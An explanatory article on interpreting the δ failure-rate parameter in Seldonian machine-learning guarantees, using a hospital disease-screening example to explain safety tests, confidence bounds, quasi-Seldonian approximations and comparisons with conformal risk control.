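# How to read δ in a Seldonian guarantee: a failure rate over repeated training datasets

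## What the guarantee says and what is random in it

A Seldonian algorithm is a machine-learning algorithm designed so that the probability of it returning a model with unwanted behaviour is at most δ (delta). The user defines the unwanted behaviour and chooses δ. *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, by Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, presented the idea in *Science* in 2019, but the central formula had already appeared in their 2017 preprint, *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*. The name comes from Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's fictional universe, where absolute laws of robotics failed to control machines.

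The *Science* paper tried the idea on two main problems: predicting students' university grades without favouring either sex, and adjusting insulin doses in simulated diabetes without making low blood sugar more common. Other researchers have extended the idea. UMass Amherst's *Seldonian Machine Learning Toolkit* lists work on classifiers trained in one city and used in another, reinforcement learning in a changing world, and machine-checked proofs of the guarantees. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) applied the same inequality to fine-tuning language models.

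The guarantee is probabilistic because an algorithm that had to be certain of never causing harm could never act, according to UMass Amherst's *AI Safety*, an introduction by the inventors' group. Any finite set of records can be unrepresentative, so any method that learns from records will sometimes go wrong, but the user can choose how often.

Suppose a hospital wants a classifier to screen patients' records for a disease. Every such classifier will miss some people who have the disease, so the hospital requires it to miss at most 10% of them. The hospital sets δ = 0.05 and holds back 1,000 records of people confirmed to have the disease for a safety test, the final check that decides whether the algorithm returns the classifier.

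### The terms

*D* is the whole dataset given to the algorithm, not a single record. The algorithm is a function *a* that takes a dataset *D* and returns an output *a*(*D*). The output is usually a model, which the literature also calls a solution and writes as θ (theta). In the hospital example, θ is one particular trained classifier.

The constraint function *g* measures the unwanted behaviour. It assigns a number to every possible model, with the convention that a model is unsafe when *g*(θ) is above zero and safe otherwise. The hospital's version is

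*g*(θ) = (share of cases that θ misses) − 0.10.

A classifier that misses 8% of cases has *g*(θ) = −0.02 and is safe, while one that misses 13% has *g*(θ) = 0.03 and is unsafe. These percentages refer to all the cases in the population that the records come from. The percentage missed among the 1,000 held-back records is only an estimate of the population percentage.

The algorithm can also return No Solution Found (NSF). It does so when it cannot certify a model, perhaps because there are too few records or because the user has asked for something impossible. Thomas and colleagues include NSF in the set of outputs and require *g*(NSF) ≤ 0, so that it counts as safe by definition; Chittepu and colleagues set *g*(NSF) = 0. Counting NSF as safe makes sense when there is an existing procedure to fall back on. If the hospital's algorithm returns NSF, for example, the doctors continue screening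 as they did before. Thomas and colleagues concede that the formulation may not be viable when there is no fallback and the algorithm must produce a new decision.

With these terms the guarantee is one line:

Pr(*g*(*a*(*D*)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

Equivalently, Pr(*g*(*a*(*D*)) > 0) ≤ δ, which means the probability that the algorithm returns an unsafe model is at most δ. An algorithm that satisfies this inequality is Seldonian. If its guarantee relies on an approximation, such as the assumption that a sample mean follows a normal distribution, researchers call it quasi-Seldonian, and the bound holds only approximately. Many of the algorithms used in practice are quasi-Seldonian because they need less data.

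Several of the sources call δ the "confidence level", but in ordinary statistical usage the confidence level is 1 − δ, so the hospital's δ = 0.05 corresponds to 95% confidence.

### Where the randomness sits

The probability in this inequality is over possible datasets *D*, and Thomas and colleagues state that *D* is the only source of randomness. The hospital would have collected different records from the same population if it had started a month later or if other patients had come in.

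Everything else follows from *D* by fixed rules. The classifier *a*(*D*) depends on the records in *D*, so it is random too. The miss rate depends on the classifier, so *g*(*a*(*D*)) is also random. For a fixed dataset, the algorithm always returns the same output, which is either safe or unsafe.

Many training methods use random numbers, for instance to set a network's starting weights. The UMass Amherst tutorial treats these numbers as part of *D*. Two runs on the same records with different random seeds therefore have different values of *D*, and they may well produce different classifiers.

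The datasets that the hospital might have drawn fall into two groups. The first contains the datasets from which the algorithm produces an unsafe classifier. The second contains the rest, including those for which it returns NSF. Under the guarantee, the chance of drawing a dataset from the first group is at most 5%. The hospital has drawn one dataset and doesn't know which group it came from.

The miss rate of a particular classifier, by contrast, involves no draw of training data at all. Whether a model produces the unwanted behaviour is, in the supplement to the *Science* paper, a deterministic property of that model. The hospital doesn't know the value of *g*(θ) for its classifier, since that would take the records of every case in the population, but not knowing a number does not make the number random. (The chance that the next case goes undetected is already inside *g*, which averages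 over people.)

### Many datasets, many models

The supplement calls the question of which terms are random "a common point of confusion" and answers it with a thought experiment. If we sampled many complete training datasets from the source that produces the data and applied the algorithm to each, we would expect "at most roughly" 100δ percent of the resulting models to produce undesirable behaviour. For the hospital, this means repeatedly collecting a full set of records from the same population, training on each set, and expecting no more than about 5 unsafe classifiers per 100 runs. The 100 runs include those that end in NSF, so the unsafe share of the classifiers that hospitals put into use can be higher than 5 percent.

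Both words in "at most roughly" carry weight.

The words "at most" make δ a ceiling on the true failure rate, which is the share of all runs that return an unsafe model. The true rate can lie anywhere between zero and δ, and it is often far below δ, so δ = 0.05 is not a forecast that 5% of runs will fail. *Plotting*, a tutorial page from UMass Amherst, reports an experiment with two rules and a δ of 0.1 for each. The program ran 1,000 trials at each of twelve dataset sizes, from 32 to 65,536 records, and the measured failure rate never rose above 0.005. At the smallest sizes the rate was zero because the algorithm returned no models at all. An algorithm that ignores its data and always returns NSF also has a failure rate of zero, so it satisfies the inequality for every δ. Thomas and colleagues call such an algorithm trivially Seldonian.

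"Roughly" is needed because the number of failures in a finite set of runs varies around its expected value. Suppose the hospital's algorithm has a true failure rate of exactly 5%, the limit. In 100 independent runs, the expected number of unsafe classifiers is 5, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 2.2. About 38% of such batches will contain more than 5 failures, and about 3% will contain 10 or more, without any breach of the guarantee. In 10,000 runs, the expected number is 500 and the standard deviation is about 22, so the observed share will usually be within half a percentage point of 5%. The inequality limits the probability of failure, which the observed share reliably approximates only when the number of runs is large.

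The supplement compares the guarantee to "probably approximately correct", or PAC, learning. In the definition in Boyd-Graber's *Classification*, the error of the learned rule must be at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ over the random draw of the sample. The hospital's 10% corresponds to ε ("approximately"), and its δ corresponds to the PAC δ ("probably"). But the PAC condition applies only once the sample is large enough, whereas the Seldonian inequality has to hold for whatever data the user brings, which is possible because the algorithm can return NSF.

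### A missed case, a bad model, a bad draw

The hospital's two percentages, 10% and 5%, apply at different levels. Most misreadings of δ come from confusing those levels.

| Level | The yes-or-no question | What varies | Limit in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A case | Does the classifier miss this person? | The person | 10%, if the classifier is safe |
| A model | Does this classifier miss more than 10% of cases? | Nothing, once the classifier exists | None: the answer is yes or no |
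| A draw of data | Does the algorithm turn this dataset into such a classifier? | The dataset | 5% |

So δ = 0.05 does not mean that a sick person has a 5% chance of going undetected. It also doesn't limit that chance to 5%, as two hypothetical algorithms show.

Suppose that one algorithm, whatever data it gets, returns a classifier that misses 9% of cases. It never exceeds the hospital's 10% limit, so its failure rate is zero, which is within δ = 0.05, but every person with the disease faces a 9% chance of a miss. Now suppose that another algorithm returns a classifier with an 11% miss rate on one dataset in five and a classifier with a 1% miss rate on the other four. Its failure rate is 20%, four times what the hospital allows, so it is not Seldonian at this δ. But averaged over datasets, a person with the disease faces a chance of 0.2 × 0.11 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 3%. Patients therefore face three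 times as much risk under the algorithm that satisfies the guarantee. This can happen because the inequality limits how often the algorithm returns a classifier with a miss rate above 10%, regardless of how far above or below 10% the miss rates are.

The misreading comes close to describing an older kind of constraint. A chance-constrained program, a standard tool of optimisation, requires Pr(*g*(θ, *W*) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ, which looks much like the Seldonian condition. But here the model θ is fixed and the random quantity is *W*, the situation the model will meet. In the supplement's robot example, *W* is the robot's environment, and δ limits the chance that this robot, with this controller, harms someone there. If *W* were the next patient, δ would limit the chance of a miss. In the Seldonian inequality, the random quantity is instead the training data *D*, and the patients are accounted for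 inside *g*. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) limits average harm by controlling the expected loss directly, and its tolerance α is not interchangeable with δ.

The inventors' own descriptions sometimes leave unclear what the probability applies to. UMass Amherst tells newcomers that Seldonian algorithms keep "the probability that they produce undesirable behavior" below a number the user picks. This is correct if "undesirable behavior" means that the algorithm has returned a model with *g*(θ) > 0, but a hospital manager will more likely take it to mean a missed tumour. *Seldonian Toolkit*, by Hoag, Kostas and colleagues, describes the group's software and says that a user could require a model with "at least 99.9% confidence (δ = 0.001)" that it will satisfy a fairness rule on unseen data. In the formula, this probability applies to the procedure that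 produced the model, although the wording suggests that it applies to one finished model.

The supplement has a medical example that mostly keeps the two levels of probability separate. A neural network classifies tumours, and the user counts it as safe if the probability of a false negative (calling a malignant tumour benign) is at most 0.1%. The constraint then limits the probability of drawing training data that leads to a network with a higher false-negative rate. The explanation has "false positives" in one place where the example needs "false negatives", but this is just a slip.

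### The constraint belongs to the algorithm

The inequality is a condition on the algorithm *a*, so a classifier can't itself be Seldonian. Thomas and colleagues say that the designer has to meet this condition while designing the algorithm, before any user supplies data. An ordinary training method with no guarantee might by luck return the same classifier as a Seldonian algorithm, with the same weights and miss rate. The two methods would differ in what they do on other datasets that could have been drawn. The term "Seldonian algorithm" covers every algorithm that meets the condition, and UMass Amherst's *A Simple Seldonian Algorithm* corrects the misconception that it refers to a single procedure.

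The supplement explains this choice by rejecting two alternative formulations. One would require a particular model θ to be safe with probability at least 1 − δ. But a particular model is either safe or unsafe, so this probability is 0 or 1 and the value of δ makes no difference. The requirement then amounts to choosing a safe model, and nobody knows in advance which models are safe.

The Seldonian inequality applies to *a*(*D*), the model the algorithm returns after all its searching, so it accounts for the effect of the search. Requiring strong evidence that each model θ is safe, judged separately, can put almost no limit on the chance of returning an unsafe one. Suppose there are 20 unsafe classifiers and each has a 5% chance of looking safe on the data. If the chances are independent, at least one will look safe with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, about 64%, and an algorithm that searches for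 a classifier that looks safe may well pick it. Without independence, the probability can be as high as 20 × 0.05, which is 100%.

A user may impose several rules, each with its own constraint function and its own δ. The hospital could add a rule that the classifier may raise a false alarm for at most 20% of healthy people, and set δ = 0.01 for that rule while leaving 0.05 for missed cases. Pr(*gᵢ*(*a*(*D*)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ*ᵢ* must then hold for every rule *i* separately. Neither 0.05 nor 0.01 by itself limits how often a run breaks at least one of the two rules. To set a single δ for both rules together, the hospital can combine them into one constraint, for example by letting *g* be the larger of the two functions, which is at most zero exactly when the classifier satisfies both rules.

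## How the safety test keeps the failure rate below δ

The designer of a Seldonian algorithm has to make the inequality hold without knowing which population the user's records will come from. Usually, the algorithm sets part of the data aside, chooses a single model using only the rest, and then tests that model once on the part it set aside. Giguere (2021), in *Safe and Practical Machine Learning*, describes this as censoring the output of a learning algorithm, which means returning NSF in place of some models the algorithm would otherwise have returned.

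The whole procedure has four steps.

1. Split the dataset *D* into two parts, *D*₁ and *D*₂.
2. Use *D*₁ to choose one model θ, the candidate.
3. Use *D*₂ to compute an upper bound *U*(θ) on *g*(θ), by a method that puts the bound below the true value in at most a share δ of the possible draws of *D*₂.
4. If *U*(θ) ≤ 0, return θ. Otherwise return NSF.

In the hospital example, *D*₂ is the 1,000 held-back records of people with the disease, and *D*₁ is the remaining records. The algorithm trains a classifier on *D*₁ and counts how many of the 1,000 cases the classifier misses. It returns the classifier only if the share missed, plus a margin for sampling error, is at most 10%.

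If there are several rules, the candidate must pass a test for each, at that rule's own δ. Some rules limit a difference in either direction, such as the gap between two groups' average prediction errors. Thomas and colleagues treat such a rule as two one-sided rules and test each at δ/2.

### Choosing the candidate

The theory doesn't fix the sizes of the two parts. The regression algorithms in the *Science* supplement put 20% of the data in *D*₁, while Giguere's worked example splits the data in half. The code in UMass' *Safety Test* tutorial puts 40% in *D*₁, and the tutorial describes that choice as arbitrary and the best split as an open question. Putting more records in *D*₁ tends to give a better candidate, but it leaves fewer in *D*₂, so the test needs a larger margin.

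The guarantee also doesn't depend on how the algorithm chooses its candidate, as UMass Amherst points out, provided that the choice doesn't use *D*₂. A careless choice only makes NSF more likely. If the hospital took the most accurate classifier on *D*₁, that classifier might miss too many cases and fail the test, leaving the hospital without a classifier.

Candidate selection therefore tries to predict the result of the test. For each model, the algorithm computes the mean and standard deviation of the unwanted behaviour on *D*₁ and uses them to calculate what the upper bound would be with as many records as *D*₂ has. In the code of UMass' *Candidate Selection*, a model predicted to pass gets its ordinary performance score, while one predicted to fail gets a score below −100,000 so that the search avoids it.

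These predictions tend to be too optimistic, because the search chose the model for its good results on *D*₁. UMass Amherst's remedy, which it calls a hack, is to double the margin during candidate selection. Under the version of the test based on Student's *t*, described below, the hospital's classifier can pass while missing up to 8.5% of the 1,000 safety records. With the margin doubled, the search proposes only classifiers that miss at most about 7.3% of the cases in *D*₁. Chittepu and colleagues also inflate the margin when they fine-tune language models, with multipliers they chose by experiment.

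An earlier reinforcement learning algorithm of the same design uses another remedy. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) found that with little data the search tended to settle on a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that looked exceptionally good but then failed the test. They proposed searching only among mixtures of the existing policy and a new one, using cross-validation on the training data to decide how far the mixture may move from the existing policy. All these methods change how often the algorithm returns NSF, but the guarantee holds without them.

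### The proof

The proof needs one property of the upper bound. For any fixed model θ,

Pr(*U*(θ) < *g*(θ)) ≤ δ,

where the probability is over draws of *D*₂.

Suppose first that *D*₁ is fixed. The candidate is then fixed too, since the algorithm chose it from *D*₁ alone. If the candidate is safe, the run cannot fail, because the algorithm returns either a safe model or NSF. If the candidate is unsafe, then *g*(θ) > 0, and it passes the test only if *U*(θ) ≤ 0. The bound *U*(θ) would then be below the true value *g*(θ), which happens in at most a share δ of the draws of *D*₂.

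Now let *D*₁ vary as well. Some draws of *D*₁ lead to a safe candidate and contribute no failures. The others lead to an unsafe candidate, which passes with probability at most δ. Averaging over all draws of *D*₁ gives

failure rate ≤ δ × Pr(the candidate is unsafe) ≤ δ.

The argument requires *D*₁ and *D*₂ to be independent, so that fixing *D*₁ leaves the distribution of *D*₂ unchanged. It does not depend on how good the training method is. Even if the search produced an unsafe classifier every time, the failure rate would be at most δ, because the test would reject nearly all of them.

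Chittepu and colleagues give a shorter version of the argument for their language-model algorithm. They observe that an unsafe output implies *g*(θ) > *U*(θ), an event with probability at most δ. But they then conclude that the candidate itself is safe with probability at least 1 − δ, which doesn't follow, because the candidate may be unsafe on most or all draws of the training data. The 1 − δ bound applies to what the algorithm returns after the test.

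### What the average is over

The first half of the proof shows that for every single *D*₁, the chance of failure over draws of *D*₂ is at most δ. This is stronger than the original inequality, which averages over the whole dataset. If the hospital kept its training records and its finished classifier, and repeatedly collected a new batch of 1,000 safety records, an unsafe classifier would pass the safety test on at most about 5 batches in 100. A safe classifier could not produce a failure on any batch.

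There is no corresponding statement for a fixed *D*₂. Suppose that the hospital's 1,000 safety records happen to contain unusually many easy cases. Unsafe classifiers will then look better than they are, and for this particular *D*₂ the algorithm might return an unsafe classifier on most draws of *D*₁. The guarantee allows this because such batches are rare. (It is also why testing a second candidate on the same records after an NSF needs separate treatment.)

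The factor Pr(the candidate is unsafe) often makes the true failure rate far lower than δ. If the hospital's search produces an unsafe candidate on 30% of draws, the failure rate is at most 0.3 × 0.05 = 1.5%. It reaches 1.5% only if every unsafe candidate has the maximum 5% chance of passing. Many have a much smaller chance. A classifier that misses 20% of cases, for example, will almost certainly miss too many of the 1,000 records to pass.

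The failure rate would come close to δ only if the algorithm proposed an unsafe candidate on nearly every run, the candidate was only just over the limit, and the upper bound fell below the true value almost as often as δ permits. A search designed to cause failures could propose a classifier with a miss rate of 10.01% on every run. Ordinary candidate selection looks for candidates on the safe side of the limit, and Thomas and colleagues report that with large amounts of data their regression algorithms tend to settle on models slightly inside it.

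### Why the safety data must stay out of the search

If the algorithm uses *D*₂ to choose the candidate, fixing *D*₁ no longer fixes the candidate, and the proof fails at its first step. In the worst case, the algorithm could build a classifier that memorises the 1,000 safety records. The classifier would miss none of them, so it would pass the safety test on every draw of *D*₂, whatever its miss rate on other patients.

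Much milder forms of reuse also break the guarantee. In 2015, Thomas and colleagues considered a search over just two policies that tests both on all the data and returns one that passes. Each test wrongly passes an unsafe policy with probability at most δ. But the algorithm can return an unsafe policy if either test is wrong, so its failure probability can be as high as 2δ.

The *Science* supplement generalises this to a set Θ of possible models. Let |Θ| be the number of models in the set, and suppose that the algorithm may return any model whose own upper bound is at most zero. Boole's inequality, which says that the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their probabilities, gives

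Pr(some unsafe model passes) ≤ δ|Θ|.

A probability cannot exceed 1, so Thomas and colleagues write that the failure probability can be as large as min{1, δ|Θ|}. This formula gives the 100% in the earlier example of 20 unsafe classifiers. It also gives 100% for a linear model with real-valued weights, which has infinitely many possible settings.

This worst case occurs only if the unsafe models pass on different draws of the data. Similar classifiers tend to miss the same patients, so they often pass or fail together, and the real failure probability may be much lower. But how often they pass together depends on the population, which the designer doesn't know.

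The search on *D*₁ has the same problem, but the hospital can ignore it. After the algorithm compares a million classifiers on *D*₁, the winner's miss rate there will be misleadingly low. The safety test doesn't use that rate. It evaluates only the winner, on new records, so the number of classifiers compared on *D*₁ doesn't weaken the δ guarantee.

The algorithm can test several candidates on *D*₂ if it corrects for the number of tests, most simply by dividing δ among them. With 20 candidates, the hospital would test each at 0.05/20 = 0.0025, and Boole's inequality would keep the total failure rate at or below 0.05. Each test would then be stricter. Under the Hoeffding bound described below, a classifier could miss at most 45 of the 1,000 records, compared with 61 for a single candidate. Giguere gives the amount of data needed as the reason for testing only one model.

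Testing candidates in a fixed order removes the need to correct for their number. *PAC Reasoning* (2025), a paper on efficient reasoning in AI models, fixes the order of its candidates before using the test data. The algorithm tests them in turn, stops at the first failure and returns the last one that passed. The hospital could do the same with a list of classifiers running from the most cautious to the least. The algorithm can return an unsafe classifier only if the first unsafe one on the list passes its test. Nobody knows which one that is, but it is fixed in advance, so it passes with probability at most δ. The drawback is that the algorithm cannot pick whichever classifier looks best on the safety records.

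### Two upper bounds

Everything so far works with any valid upper bound. The original algorithms use two, one based on Hoeffding's inequality and the other on Student's *t*.

Hoeffding's inequality applies to independent measurements that lie within a known range. If there are *m* measurements with average *Z̄* and a range of width *b*, the upper bound on the true mean is

*Z̄* + *b*√(ln(1/δ) / 2*m*).

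This holds for every *m* and for any distribution within the range. Giguere's worked example has the same form as the hospital's rule. Each record counts as 1 if the model causes the unwanted event and 0 if it doesn't, so *b* = 1. The bound on *g* is then the expression above minus the permitted rate.

For the hospital, ln(1/0.05) ≈ 3.00, and the margin is √(3.00/2,000) ≈ 0.0387. The classifier therefore passes the safety test only if its miss rate on the safety records is at most 0.10 − 0.0387 = 0.0613, or at most 61 misses out of 1,000.

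The bound based on Student's *t* also uses *s*, the standard deviation of the measurements:

*Z̄* + *t*·*s*/√*m*.

Here *t* is the value that a Student *t* variable with *m* − 1 degrees of freedom stays below with probability 1 − δ. For 1,000 records and δ = 0.05, *t* is about 1.646. With 85 misses, the observed rate is 0.085 and the margin is about 0.0145, so the upper bound is 0.0995 and the classifier passes. With 86 misses, the upper bound is 0.1006 and the classifier fails.

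The hospital therefore accepts up to 61 misses under one bound and up to 85 under the other. The table below gives a classifier's chance of passing each test, calculated from the binomial distribution.

| True miss rate | Chance of passing: Hoeffding (at most 61 misses) | Chance of passing: Student's *t* (at most 85 misses) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 8% | 1.3% | 74% |
| Just above 10% | 0.0008% | 6.1% |
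| 10.5% | under 0.0001% | 2.0% |
| 12% | under 0.0001% | 0.02% |

The Hoeffding test is extremely conservative. The user has allowed an unsafe classifier to pass 5% of the time, but even one that is barely unsafe passes only about 8 times in a million. Because the test is so strict, the hospital also has to throw away good classifiers. A classifier that misses 8% of cases is comfortably within the rule, but it fails the test about 99 times in 100.

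Part of the reason is that Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for every distribution within the range, including the most variable one. For a yes-or-no outcome, the most variable distribution comes from a classifier that misses half of all cases, which gives a standard deviation of 0.5. A classifier that misses 8.5% has a standard deviation of only about 0.28, and the *t* bound is tighter when the standard deviation is smaller. If a classifier misses exactly 8% of the safety records, the hospital would need about 3,750 records to pass it under Hoeffding and about 500 under *t*. With fewer than 150 records, the Hoeffding test returns NSF even if the classifier misses nobody.

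The *t* test, by contrast, passes a classifier just above the limit about 6% of the time, which is more than the 5% that the user allowed. The *t* bound is exact only when the sample mean is normally distributed, and an average of zeros and ones is only approximately normal.

In this example, the approximation makes the test slightly too lenient. A sample that happens to contain few misses also has a lower standard deviation, so the margin shrinks when the observed miss rate is misleadingly low. At 85 misses, the estimated standard error is 0.0088, while the true standard error for a classifier with a 10% miss rate is 0.0095. Using the true value would make the cut-off 84 misses rather than 85.

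The excess is small, and the averaging in the proof reduces it further. The whole algorithm's failure rate is at most 6.1% times the share of draws on which the candidate is unsafe. It can exceed 5% only if more than about four-fifths of the candidates are unsafe and nearly all of those are only slightly unsafe.

### Quasi-Seldonian algorithms

An algorithm that uses the Hoeffding test satisfies the inequality for every population, provided that the records are independent and the range is correct. With the *t* test, it is only quasi-Seldonian. In the 2015 paper, the corresponding terms are "safe" and "semi-safe". A semi-safe algorithm would be safe except that it makes "a false but reasonable assumption".

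The authors' main argument for accepting such an assumption is that it saves data. The *Science* supplement has a simulated example in which an algorithm predicts job applicants' aptitude from their résumés. The average prediction errors for two groups may differ by at most 0.1, with δ = 0.05. The Hoeffding version needed around 300,000 applicants, more data than many users have, before it returned a model more often than not. The *t* version needed around 10,000, and its measured error rate stayed below δ.

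Thomas and colleagues add that researchers routinely use the same approximations, including in high-risk medical research. The 2015 paper also argues that assuming normality may be a minor concern compared with assuming that future data will resemble past data, which every version of the algorithm does. If that second assumption is wrong, switching to Hoeffding's inequality won't restore the guarantee.

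The approximation's reliability depends on the problem, and the 2015 paper's experiment is more reassuring than the hospital's case. Thomas and colleagues computed 95% lower bounds on the mean of a distribution with a long upper tail, using samples of 20 to 2,000 and averaging over 100,000 trials. A concentration inequality, which like Hoeffding's does not assume normality, never gave a wrong bound. The *t* bound's error rate was below 5% on small samples and approached 5% on large ones. A bootstrap method, which estimates the sampling distribution by repeatedly resampling the data, had an error rate near 5% at all sample sizes.

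But that experiment needed a lower bound, whereas the hospital needs an upper one. When data have a long upper tail, samples with a high average also tend to have a high standard deviation, which pushes a lower bound further down and makes it cautious. Samples with a low average tend to have a low standard deviation, which makes an upper bound too low. Misses are skewed in the same way because they are mostly zeros with a few ones, so the *t* test is slightly too lenient for the hospital. The authors warn that the caution in their experiment is "not a real guarantee" and that the error rate may exceed δ in other cases.

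The excess can be large when the unwanted event is rare. For example, the tumour classifier from the supplement may miss at most 0.1% of malignant tumours. If the safety data contain 1,000 malignant tumours and the classifier misses none, the standard deviation is zero, so the margin is also zero and the classifier passes. If it misses even one, it fails. A classifier with a miss rate just above 0.1% has a 0.999^1,000 ≈ 37% chance of missing none, so it passes more than seven times as often as δ = 0.05 permits. The normal approximation is poor here, even with 1,000 tumours, because only about one miss is expected.

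Hoeffding's bound would be valid in this case but impractical, since it needs about 1.5 million malignant tumours before any network can pass. For a simple yes-or-no rate, though, the number of misses follows a binomial distribution, so the user can calculate the cut-off exactly. For the tumour network, 2,995 malignant tumours with no misses are enough at δ = 0.05. For the hospital, the exact cut-off is 84 misses, and a classifier with a miss rate just above 10% stays within it about 4.9% of the time. This test is valid for every population, like Hoeffding's, and its cut-off is only one miss stricter than the *t* test's. The case for approximations is stronger for measures with no such exact calculation, such as differences between groups' prediction errors or estimates of how a new policy would perform.

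Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that a user may not know which false assumptions a quasi-Seldonian algorithm relies on, and that some assumptions could be bad enough to make using it irresponsible. They ask researchers to state the assumptions clearly. They also reject calling an algorithm with a *t* test Seldonian on condition that people apply it only where the relevant sum is normally distributed, because on real problems the sum will be only approximately normal.

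By this standard, the language-model algorithm of Chittepu and colleagues is quasi-Seldonian, because the proof that its failure probability is at most δ assumes that the harm estimates follow a normal distribution. The paper states this assumption alongside the theorem and offers Hoeffding's inequality as a substitute when the estimates are bounded. The abstract mentions the proof but not the assumption.

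## A limit on bad models compared with a limit on average harm

Under the Seldonian guarantee, at most 5% of the datasets the hospital might have drawn may lead the algorithm to return a classifier that misses more than 10% of cases. The hospital could instead ask for a marginal guarantee, which limits the chance that the next person with the disease goes undetected, averaged over both the dataset and the new case. A marginal guarantee does not separately limit the miss rate for any one dataset.

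### How conformal risk control works

*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to get such a guarantee. It extends conformal prediction, which uses held-out data to turn a model's output into a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. Conformal risk control uses the held-out data to tune one setting of a trained model so that the expected value of a loss stays below a limit. This works for any bounded loss that never increases as the setting becomes more cautious.

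Suppose the hospital's classifier gives each patient a score and flags everyone at or above a threshold. Lowering the threshold can only reduce the number of missed cases, though it raises more false alarms. The hospital chooses the highest threshold that satisfies

(total loss on the *n* held-out records + *B*) / (*n* + 1) ≤ α.

Here α is the limit on average harm and *B* is the largest possible loss on one record. A missed case counts as a loss of 1, so *B* = 1. With 1,000 records and α = 0.10, the threshold may miss up to 99 of them.

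To see why this works, we can add the next person with the disease to the 1,000 on record. If the hospital could see all 1,001 scores, it could choose the highest threshold that misses at most 100 of them. Each of the 1,001 people is equally likely to be the new one, so the chance of missing that person would be at most 100/1,001, just under 10%. The hospital can't see the new score, so it counts the new person as a miss and allows at most 99 misses among the other 1,000. The resulting threshold is never higher than the one based on all 1,001 scores, so it can't miss more people.

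The argument needs the records and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. It also needs the loss to shrink as caution increases. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that without this second condition, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to *B*. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) drops the second condition and relies instead on the algorithm's stability, which is how little the result changes when one data point is added or removed.

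### Neither limit implies the other

Suppose an algorithm returns a classifier with a 0% miss rate for half of all training datasets and one with a 20% miss rate for the other half. The average miss rate is 10%, so the algorithm satisfies a marginal guarantee at α = 0.10. But half of its classifiers exceed the hospital's limit, ten times the share that δ = 0.05 allows.

Suppose that for 95% of training datasets, another algorithm returns a classifier with a 10% miss rate, and for the other 5% it returns one that misses everybody. The algorithm satisfies the Seldonian guarantee exactly. Its average miss rate is 0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 1 = 14.5%, which violates the marginal guarantee.

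Conformal risk control resembles the first algorithm more than one might expect, because it keeps the average close to the limit instead of well below it. If no two patients have the same score, the hospital's threshold has an average miss rate of 9.99%, but the miss rate exceeds 10% on about 48% of datasets. The excess is usually small, and the miss rate is above 12% on only about 2% of datasets.

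With fewer records, the miss rate varies much more from dataset to dataset. Nine records are enough for the method to work at α = 0.10, provided that the threshold misses none of them. The average miss rate is still 10%, but 39% of datasets give a miss rate above 10%, and 13% give one above 20%.

An experiment by Angelopoulos and colleagues shows the same pattern. They used 1,000 images to tune a model that marks polyps in images of the gut, with a limit of 10% on the average share of polyp pixels missed. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the mean share missed was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. The average was within the limit, as the theorem guarantees, but if the results were spread roughly symmetrically, about 45% of the splits exceeded 10%. Part of the spread comes from measuring each result on only 781 other images.

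### Converting one limit into the other

Let *H* be the miss rate that results from a run, and let ε be the hospital's limit of 10%. Under the Seldonian guarantee, *H* is at most ε on a share of at least 1 − δ of datasets, and at most 1 on the rest. The average is therefore largest when *H* equals ε on the good datasets and 1 on the bad ones:

average harm ≤ (1 − δ)ε + δ = ε + δ(1 − ε).

For ε = 0.10 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 14.5%. The second example reaches this figure, so the bound can't be improved without further information. The bound also assumes that the hospital's fallback after NSF keeps the miss rate within ε.

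The hospital can bound the average miss rate more tightly because it knows how the safety test works. An unsafe candidate with true miss rate *h* raises the average by at most (*h* − 0.10) times its chance of passing. A classifier that misses everybody adds nothing because it never passes. With the exact cut-off of 84 misses in 1,000, the product is largest near *h* = 10.4%, where the classifier passes about 2% of the time and the product is less than 0.0001. The average miss rate is therefore at most about 10.01%. The inequality alone allows 14.5%, so a user who knows only δ and ε has to plan for that rate.

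Going from the average to δ is harder. Markov's inequality says that a non-negative quantity with average at most α exceeds ε with probability at most α/ε:

Pr(*H* > ε) ≤ α/ε.

At α = ε = 0.10 the right-hand side is 1, so the inequality sets no limit. To get δ = 0.05 at ε = 0.10, the hospital would have to set α = 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005. Conformal risk control would then let the threshold miss only 4 of the 1,000 records, and the hospital would probably have to flag very many healthy people.

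### Training-conditional validity

Markov's inequality gives such a loose bound because it uses only the average. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) shows that the standard form of conformal prediction, which keeps its calibration data separate from its training data, satisfies a much tighter bound. Vovk calls a predictor (ε, δ)-valid if, whatever the population, its error rate on new cases is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ over the data used to build it. This is called training-conditional validity because it concerns the error rate once the data are fixed. If *g* is the error rate minus ε, the definition is the same as the Seldonian inequality.

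Vovk's simpler result uses Hoeffding's inequality. A predictor tuned for an average error rate of α, with *n* calibration records, is (ε, δ)-valid if

ε ≥ α + √(ln(1/δ) / 2*n*).

The margin is the same as in the Hoeffding safety test, 0.0387 for the hospital, so setting α to about 0.061 is enough. A tighter calculation uses the binomial distribution directly and allows α = 0.085. The table shows the effect of each choice on a threshold tuned on the 1,000 records, again assuming that no two scores are equal.

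| How the hospital tunes the threshold | Most misses allowed in 1,000 | Average miss rate | Share of datasets with a miss rate above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| For an average of 10% | 99 | 9.99% | 48% |
| For ε = 0.10, δ = 0.05, by the binomial | 84 | 8.5% | 4.9% |
| For the same, by Hoeffding | 60 | 6.1% | under 0.001% |
| For the same, by Markov | 4 | 0.5% | practically zero |

The binomial row has the same cut-off as the exact safety test. Vovk notes that his guarantees are very similar to those for a model's error rate on a held-out set. The safety test counts one classifier's misses, while the conformal method fixes the number of misses and adjusts the threshold to reach that number.

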